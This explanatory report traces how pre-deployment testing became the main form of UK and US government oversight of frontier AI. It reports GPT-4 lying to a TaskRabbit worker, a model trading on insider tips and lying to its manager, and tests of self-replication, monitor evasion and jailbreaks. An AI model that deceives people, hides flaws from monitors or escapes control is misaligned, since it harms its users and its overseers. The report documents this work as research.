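# Pre-deployment model testing as the default form of government AI oversight

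## What is pre-deployment model testing, and what else could a government do?

Pre-deployment model testing means examining an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it to outside users. AI companies and a few nonprofit evaluators developed the practice. Since late 2023, it has also been the main form of oversight that the British and American governments apply to the most advanced models. They do it through two agencies that have no legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

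The British agency opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Both names are shortened to UK AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the agency's work revolves around access to the most advanced models before release, which companies grant out of goodwill.

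The American agency began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It signed its most recent agreements with developers as CAISI.

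The May 2026 agreements are with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, based on figures in an Associated Press report that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

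Besides testing a risky product before release, governments can ban it until an authority licenses it, gather evidence about its effects once people are using it, investigate its failures, or inspect the places where organisations use it. Why did pre-deployment testing become the default for AI, and what does that choice leave out?

### Models, tests and safeguards

A model is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers that the developer's computers have adjusted using huge amounts of text and other data. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI builds around its models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, as GPT-6.2 Astra was on its release. Frontier status affects which models get tested, because UK AISI said at the outset that it could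 not examine every model and would choose by estimated risk. It would estimate that risk from rough indicators such as the amount of computing used in training and how widely the developer meant to offer access.

An evaluation is a structured test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described an early example in which staff asked a set of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

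Red-teaming means having people or programs act as adversaries to find a model's harmful behaviour or weaknesses in its safeguards, the measures that limit what users can get from it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this in an audit in spring 2026. Its investigators posed as users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and asked for help planning attacks. They ran into refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts, but got past these on every platform in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

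Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to draw out a model's full ability. A tester who only types questions into a chat window might conclude that a model cannot break into a computer network, when it could do so with internet access, a place to store files and many attempts. It is still unclear how far elicitation can go. AI Security Institute staff wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that they had a long way to go before they could claim to reach the most a motivated user might achieve.

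Capability tests and safeguard tests require different versions of a model. To learn the most that a model can do, testers want its safeguards off, and NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Results from these versions show what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer gets, so press reports of alarming test results are easy to misread.

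### One model from training to use

Outsiders rarely see a model while its developer is training it. Licensing forbids an activity or product until an authority permits it, and it could apply even this early if a law required permission for large training runs. An incident regime, meaning rules for reporting, investigating and learning from failures and near misses, could also apply during training. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. A near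 miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Pre-deployment" ordinarily means before *outside* users get the model, but the developer's own staff can start using it earlier. A test in the last weeks before release may therefore come well after internal use has begun. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named weak controls on training, testing and internal deployment among ten failings in UK safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

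Next the developer may share the model with selected partners, such as security firms or large customers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. These are models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

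General release comes next. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked the public version's barriers against cyberattacks. The model solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. Staff had expected that test to last them for months. OpenAI released the model with stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access. UK AISI published its findings two weeks after the release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report. The developer and the government may have known the result earlier.

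Post-market surveillance is the systematic collection of evidence about a product's effects once it is released and in use. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which runs databases where doctors, patients and manufacturers report harm from drugs and medical devices. An equivalent for AI might gather reports of fraud, bad medical advice or failed software from across many products.

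Governments also test models after release, which is different from surveillance. Both institutes do this, and the GAO audit tested widely used products. But GAO's investigators invented their own scenarios, so they learned what the products *would* do for an attacker, not how often attackers had tried. GAO accepted Anthropic's point that its tests captured one moment, with too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for ranking the platforms.

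Last, businesses and public bodies build the model into their own products and routines. A deployment-context review assesses the model in that setting, along with its users, data, permissions and human checks. An early UK AISI experiment illustrates why the setting matters. Researchers had a language model play a teenager's "friend", as some apps do, and recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat only 13% of the time and usually suggested historian instead.

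The experiment measured a bias in the model. Whether that bias harms real teenagers depends on whether a school buys such a product, whether the product has information about the parents' jobs, and whether a careers adviser reads the output before the pupil does. Testing the model alone cannot reveal any of this. The AI Security Institute concedes that factors outside an AI system affect its risks and make them hard to assess by evaluating only the system. The model may also change after its test, and the institute lists new tools such as web search, further training for a specialist field, and the ability to handle longer inputs as reasons to test again.

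### Measurement, judgement and authority

UK AISI measured GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability and reported that the model had solved the test in about five hours, but OpenAI made the release decision. Deciding whether a product with that ability is acceptable, given its safeguards, requires a judgement about risk as well as a measurement, and holding the product back requires authority.

People often confuse these, partly because in older fields a single agency does them all. The US road safety regulator, which the Associated Press report in La Nación mentions as a contrast, crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. A reader who hears that a government institute has tested an AI model may well assume that the model met a pass mark. But the AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", that its goal was not to designate any system as safe,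 and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions.

A pass mark is possible in principle. UK AISI has worked on capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that should trigger protective action if a test finds them, and it hopes to settle in advance which results would show that a model has reached one. That would turn part of the judgement into a rule, but someone would still have to set the thresholds, and someone would need the power to enforce them. At present, developers set their own. The Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, so the same test result could lead one company to delay a model and another to sell it.

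Proposals from late 2026 divide the work differently. Under the committee's proposal, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and a new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce their decisions. The regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment or suspend a service.

In Washington, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would give more of the work to one agency, the NSA. Developers would have to open covered models to the NSA for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk. Neither plan was law at the end of November. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* still *offered*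 companies the institute's help with independent evaluation.

### The five tools compared

The table describes each tool in its basic form. The last column gives the minimum legal power the tool needs to work at all, and what it needs if companies do not cooperate.

| Tool | When it applies | What it examines | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Before outside users get the model | The model's capabilities and safeguards | None if the developer agrees; otherwise a right of access |
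| Licensing | Before the step that needs permission, such as training or release | Whether the developer meets the conditions of the licence | A law that forbids the step without permission |
| Post-market surveillance | From first outside use until withdrawal | Effects on users and third parties, across many uses | None for public or volunteered data; otherwise a duty on companies to record and share it |
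| Incident regime | After a failure or near miss, at any stage from training onward | One event and its causes | None for voluntary reports; otherwise a duty to report and powers to investigate |
| Deployment-context review | Before an organisation puts the model to work, and again when the setting changes | The model together with its users, data, permissions and human checks | None where a public body reviews its own use; otherwise authority over the organisation using the model |

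Licensing is the only one of these options that cannot be voluntary. Registration obliges a developer to tell the government about a model, but the developer can proceed without waiting for permission. McKernon and colleagues propose a compulsory register of frontier models and explicitly leave licensing out of their proposal.

Governments can also combine these tools. If a model must pass a test before it can be sold, the test is part of a licence, or something very like one. The Gottheimer bill comes close to this arrangement. A licence might also require its holder to report incidents. Testers can use patterns in surveillance data to decide what to look for in the next model, which would be hard to guess from the laboratory.

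The ten failings listed by the Commons committee give a rough idea of where British MPs think a testing institute falls short. Several concern testing, such as the lack of a right of access to models and of independent checks on developers' safety claims. Others concern powers to halt unsafe development, compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The list also covers models that nobody can recall after release because people have already copied them. No item specifically covers routine surveillance of models in use or review of the settings in which organisations use them.

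## How did AI companies and nonprofits come to test models before release?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest had about 1.5 billion.

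OpenAI called this staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions tended to write more reliably, so the company could study a weaker version in public use before deciding about a stronger one. Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. It admitted that this monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

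Four universities and institutes studied the model too. Cornell, for example, studied how easily AI-generated disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use GPT-2. OpenAI either gave partners the model under a legal agreement, which took extensive negotiation, or let them query it through a secure interface. It published a generic version of the agreement because it expected such partnerships to matter more as AI systems became more powerful.

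Much of OpenAI's evidence came from watching how people used the smaller versions, which is closer to post-market surveillance than to pre-deployment testing. Holding back the largest version also had a limited effect. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could now replicate GPT-2 even if OpenAI withheld it.

### Red-teaming at DeepMind and Anthropic

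In 2016 Microsoft took down a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company admitted to a "critical oversight". Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wanted to catch such oversights before release without paying people to write every test by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, they had one language model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a third model flag offensive answers.

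The researchers gave the question-writing model a prompt that was little more than the heading of a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million questions, and 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, drew an offensive reply. The team then trained the model to provoke more of these replies. The rate rose above 40%, but the model was mostly exploiting one weakness, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Perez and colleagues also warned that a flawed classifier could miss failures, and that finding no failures would be evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question asked.

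For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, some with safeguards and some without. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they got larger. The other types showed no clear trend with size.

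Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a scoring model to recognise harmful replies, and used that model to build safeguards. Red-teaming therefore helped to repair models as well as measure them. The measurements were rough, because people who reviewed a sample of the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Nobody tried to get malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code. When a worker asked for bomb-making instructions, the researchers could not be sure that the worker knew enough to judge the answer. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such subjects.

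### Outside experts and GPT-4

OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it. It finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting the experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards, in repeated rounds as OpenAI added protections. OpenAI described the testing in a "system card", an account of the model's risks and the company's response to them, attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

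Weapons experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy, but the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. They assessed what the model could do, not how likely anyone was to use it to develop weapons. Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks to exploit them.

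OpenAI acknowledged that most of these experts had advanced education or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its recruitment probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The choice of what to test for therefore already reflected the concerns of a fairly small group of professionals before any government institute existed.

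### What ARC Evals tested

One of the outside groups was ARC Evals (later METR), then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. A model that can do this could earn money and rent computers to run more copies of itself, and people might then struggle to limit what it did.

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task) and did not get the final version. It connected the model to a program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC also tested the model on separate steps, such as phishing (tricking someone into giving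 up a password), installing another language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples in the system card to illustrate particular concerns. In this one, the model succeeded at a single step of a task that it failed overall.

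ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. The system card called the experiments preliminary and said a reliable judgement would require tests on the final model and fine-tuning by ARC itself. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without either step.

A fuller account came later that year. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do all of the following without help:

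- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install itself on new systems and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

The definition did not include breaking out of the developer's computers, because the team wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the model.

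The team built four agents, three using versions of GPT-4 and one using Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The tasks were deliberately easier than real replication. The team argued that an agent able to survive and spread in the real world should manage most or all of them, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from having that ability. The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts, all on four simple tasks such as finding a password in a set of files.

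The phishing task shows how the agents failed. A Harvard student agreed to be the target, and staff were ready to intercept any email. One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page, and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. It also refused to continue ten times. Each time, staff replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", because they wanted to learn what the agent could do if it didn't refuse.

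Kinniment and colleagues also compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released one. The released version was more capable and completed a few more tasks, which they offered as a possible example of further training increasing a dangerous ability. However, the early version could also handle less text at once, so further training may not explain the whole difference.

The team thought it highly unlikely that casual users of these models could come close to the threshold without fine-tuning. But better software around a model, further training or a larger model could change that conclusion, and the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless someone also tested those models partway through training.

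### Turning results into decisions

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes set out a general plan in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or comparable political disruption. They argued that developers needed two kinds of evidence.

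Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model is *able* to cause such harm. The paper lists nine areas, including cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and self-proliferation, which is close to what ARC had tested. Alignment evaluations measure whether a model is *inclined* to cause harm, such as by pursuing goals that nobody gave it or resisting shutdown. They also cover whether the model resists malicious users who want to use its dangerous abilities.

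The split matters because it is harder to show that a model will behave well than to test what it can do. Testers can look for an ability by trying to draw it out. To show that a model will behave well, they need confidence about a huge range of situations, including ones they have not imagined, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only while being tested. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong protections against misuse and very strong evidence that it would behave as intended.

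Results were meant to affect several decisions:

- **Training.** Developers would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs, then test the new model at intervals. A worrying result could lead them to delay or pause training, change their methods or build a weaker model.
- **Deployment.** Results would feed a risk assessment covering whether to release the model and with what restrictions. Access would widen gradually as evidence of safety accumulated, and monitoring and testing would continue after release.
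- **Security.** A model with dangerous abilities would need stronger protection against thieves, insiders and the model's own actions, such as tight limits on its network access.

Developers would also report results to outsiders. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in it could lead companies to release risky models. Testers can also miss an ability. GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

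The paper recommended that developers adopt internal policies for responding to test results, and the largest companies soon published such policies. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release. Anthropic followed with its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework in December. Under such a policy a company commits to stronger safeguards or a halt if tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, though the company could still revise its own thresholds. OpenAI's first version graded risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed release only if a model scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. METR, which has published a comparison of these policies, describes them as commitments to evaluate and mitigate severe risks.

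### Four assumptions of company testing

By then the practice rested on four assumptions: the model is what to examine, release is when to decide, the developer grants access, and the developer makes the decision. The people who built the practice had reasons for working this way and often recorded the drawbacks.

Many governance proposals, including the draft EU AI Act, focused on risky *uses* of AI. But a model with dangerous enough abilities could cause harm even in an application that looked harmless, so Shevlane and colleagues wanted tools for judging both models and uses, and devoted their paper to models. They set aside harms that depend mainly on social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about those. Ganguli and colleagues likewise tested a general chat assistant because people could type anything into it, and acknowledged that this left out other products built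 on language models. In its system card, OpenAI recommended testing powerful systems in context as well, since safety depends partly on how people use them.

Testing before release was meant to let developers fix failures before they harmed users. Shevlane and colleagues added that release greatly increases a model's contact with the outside world, and therefore its potential risk. But a developer can only decide whether to release a model while it still controls it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it through a hosted service in 2022. Shevlane and colleagues also considered earlier stages important. They called avoiding the training of dangerous models the "first line of defence", and thought that even internal use might require testing first.

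They argued that nothing could replace a developer's own tests, because its staff understand the model's design and can usually examine it more deeply than outsiders can. Independent evaluators were also scarce, and sharing results or elicitation methods too widely might help attackers or prompt competitors to rush. But testers who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who received early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

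Years later, much of what outsiders could test still depended on company permission. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 11 evaluations up to November 2025, eight of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

The developer also made the final decision, partly because it had to weigh benefits as well as risks. OpenAI described GPT-4's release as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. It had recruited forecasters to study whether the launch might speed up a race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk, but OpenAI released the model sooner.

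Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers had a special responsibility because they had the models and the expertise, and were the most likely to release something dangerous by accident. But they also recommended compulsory outside audits and regulation making clear that nobody should deploy a model that poses extreme risks. They suggested that risky training might one day need approval from an auditor or regulator. Neither Britain nor the United States had such a regulator in May 2023.

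## How did company and nonprofit testing move into the British and American governments?

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can be used for many different tasks. The taskforce's main job was to help Britain build and adopt these models, not to test them. The money would go into infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers also promised work on safety and reliability, partly because they thought businesses and the public would need to trust AI before adopting it.

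Safety became more prominent over the summer. In June ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, to chair the taskforce. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus in the months before that autumn's global summit in Britain. It also said AI companies would give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

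The taskforce could hardly have used this access at that point. When Hogarth arrived, the taskforce's department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join.

On 7 September ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the group's role in evaluating risk from the most advanced models (Parallel Parliament, 2023). In its first progress report, published the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop evaluations, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". In under five months, the programme's main purpose had shifted from adopting AI to testing it.

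### The people who joined

The taskforce and the institute that replaced it announced their senior recruits, advisers and partners in progress reports. The table gives the careers of some of them.

| Person | Earlier work | Role with the British government |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Ran OpenAI's language model alignment team; co-founded the Alignment Research Center | Member of the taskforce's advisory board from September 2023 |
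| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability | Joined the taskforce in October 2023; the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Co-led a team at Google Brain; led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research director at the institute; appointment announced in February 2024 |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model | Led work for the taskforce at Trail of Bits, a security firm |
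| Saffron Huang | Co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit | Secondment to the taskforce to develop tests of social effects |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team; led efforts for a large public red-teaming event | Research director announced in October 2023; had stepped back by February 2024 |
| Yarin Gal | Led a machine-learning group at Oxford University | Research director from September 2023, while keeping his Oxford post |

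Several of these people had helped write the papers that shaped company testing. Christiano and Leung co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the May 2023 plan for basing decisions about training and release on test results. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, another member of the taskforce's advisory board, and Divya Siddarth, who joined on secondment with Huang. Irving and Huang co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 paper on using one language model to red-team another. This is strong evidence that the ideas moved into government with the people who wrote them, although it doesn't show who chose any particular test.

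The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), in its second progress report, described Leung's work at OpenAI as focusing on regulation, international governance and safety protocols for future models. Leung's experience was therefore in deciding what companies and governments should do about dangerous models, rather than in running tests. Irving was best known for "debate", a proposed way to keep AI systems that surpass people aligned with human intentions. He had also run research teams, experience that the British government almost entirely lacked.

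Christiano's career links the nonprofit testers to both governments. He co-founded the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals, the team that tested GPT-4, began. He was an adviser in Britain, but he had much more direct influence over testing as head of AI safety at the US institute, which appointed him in April 2024. The appointment alone doesn't show that the American tests copied ARC's.

Staff and advice also came from outside the companies and AI safety nonprofits. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had started collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, led research on social effects. David Krueger of Cambridge helped to set up the taskforce before returning to academia. The advisory board included the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser and a practising doctor. National security officials therefore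 helped to shape the work from the beginning, well before the institute put "Security" in its name.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June 2023 to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. This measure suited a team that needed to examine unfamiliar systems quickly. It also favoured people from AI laboratories and safety groups, since years spent inspecting medicines or aircraft would not have counted. The taskforce admitted that it could not match company pay and appealed to its recruits' sense of mission instead.

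### Contracts, borrowed tests and new ones

The taskforce also brought in organisations that already tested models. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partners, including the research organisation RAND, as well as ARC Evals, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study how AI systems might deceive people or escape human control. The partners Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty received contracts to examine how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and how well current safeguards worked, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*.

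The AI Safety Institute later described what some of these partners had done for the taskforce:

- Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and extracting data, and compared language models with experts on each. It concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The finding rested on expert judgement, because nobody measured how novices did without a model.
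- Faculty tried to get past models' safeguards. Basic prompting worked immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.
- Apollo put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and told it that insider trading was illegal. After receiving an inside tip, the model traded on it 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. The institute cautioned that one artificial example could not show how often models would do this in real use.
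- Redwood had a strong model write code containing deliberate flaws and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, supplied its test in which an AI agent tried to steal a student's login details. The government thus included nonprofit research published in 2023 in its presentation to ministers and executives at that November's summit. The institute later stressed that these demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations.

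The contracts and demonstrations document a direct transfer of some methods, but for others there is only a resemblance. The institute planned "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with a model to what they can do with existing tools such as a search engine. OpenAI's weapons experts had made a similar comparison for GPT-4. But the institute did not credit OpenAI with the idea, which could easily have come from the ordinary experimental practice of comparing people who have a new tool with people who don't.

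The institute started from the work of companies and nonprofits, then added tools of its own. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Its staff had also developed agents good enough to rank among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants.

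### Bletchley and the British institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration about AI's risks. A smaller meeting on the second day, which did not include China, produced a separate statement with the agreement on testing. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

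In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to build their own testing teams, share results where safe, and explore staff exchanges.

A UK government press release presented this as a move away from companies being solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. That was true of testing but less so of decisions, since the statement did not require companies to hand over a model by any date and set no consequence for a bad result. Developers were still responsible for testing their own models for safety and reducing the risks they found.

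The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute kept the testing and research. The taskforce's original purpose, work on new public-sector uses of AI and on Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed with the department. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI, conducting safety research, and helping governments, companies and researchers exchange information.

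The document gave several reasons for the state to run evaluations itself. Developers had no common standard for testing, and outsiders could not verify the results that companies reported. National security tests also required very sensitive knowledge. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, added that running these tests could have legal consequences for private organisations.

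Government evaluators would therefore do work that companies and nonprofits could not easily do. But the founding document defined an evaluation as a way to understand a system better, not as "a pass/fail test". It said the results would help companies and governments make better-informed decisions.

The document also described work well beyond testing before release. Evaluations of social effects would happen partly after release and draw on usage data and incident reports. The institute might help create a process for researchers and the public to report harms from AI products, and it might collect and share data on how people used AI. These ideas resemble post-market surveillance and an incident regime. But the document mostly offered them as possibilities, while it made an evaluation process for the next generation of models part of the institute's core work.

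All of that testing depended on company goodwill. In June, the companies had promised to give the taskforce access, but only days before the summit it was still working with them to secure it. The promise had been made to the taskforce, so the government wrote that it "will seek" the same access for the institute.

The following February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that pre-deployment testing had begun. In May the institute confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before release, but did not name the model. Most of a year had passed between the June 2023 promise and the announcement of a completed test.

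### American promises and a reporting order

The White House began with company promises too. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to testing their systems before release, partly through independent experts. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and to let outsiders report vulnerabilities. The White House announced the pledges in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and promised to pursue legislation as well.

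Most of the companies already ran internal red-teaming exercises. All seven now also agreed to let outside experts test their systems before public release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Officials acknowledged that some companies were already keeping some of the commitments. The administration had therefore adopted an existing industry practice and asked more companies to follow it. Unlike the British taskforce, it was not yet proposing to do the testing itself.

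Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any already released. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the models a new one had to exceed. A company could therefore release a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without being bound by these commitments.

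The second round of pledges, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the same company's current best, which brought in companies behind the frontier. Both rounds were supposed to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and one White House official called the July pledges "a bridge to where we need to go".

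On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Until officials set another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

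The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report their training plans, their protections against theft, who possessed the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and the results of red-teaming. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on how to conduct red-teaming. Until NIST issued it, developers had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication.

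The order included self-replication, which ARC had tested in GPT-4 earlier that year. The drafters may have taken the idea from that test, but the order does not mention ARC. The order also treated a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from its dangerous abilities. Government testers later reasoned similarly when they asked what a model could do with its safeguards removed.

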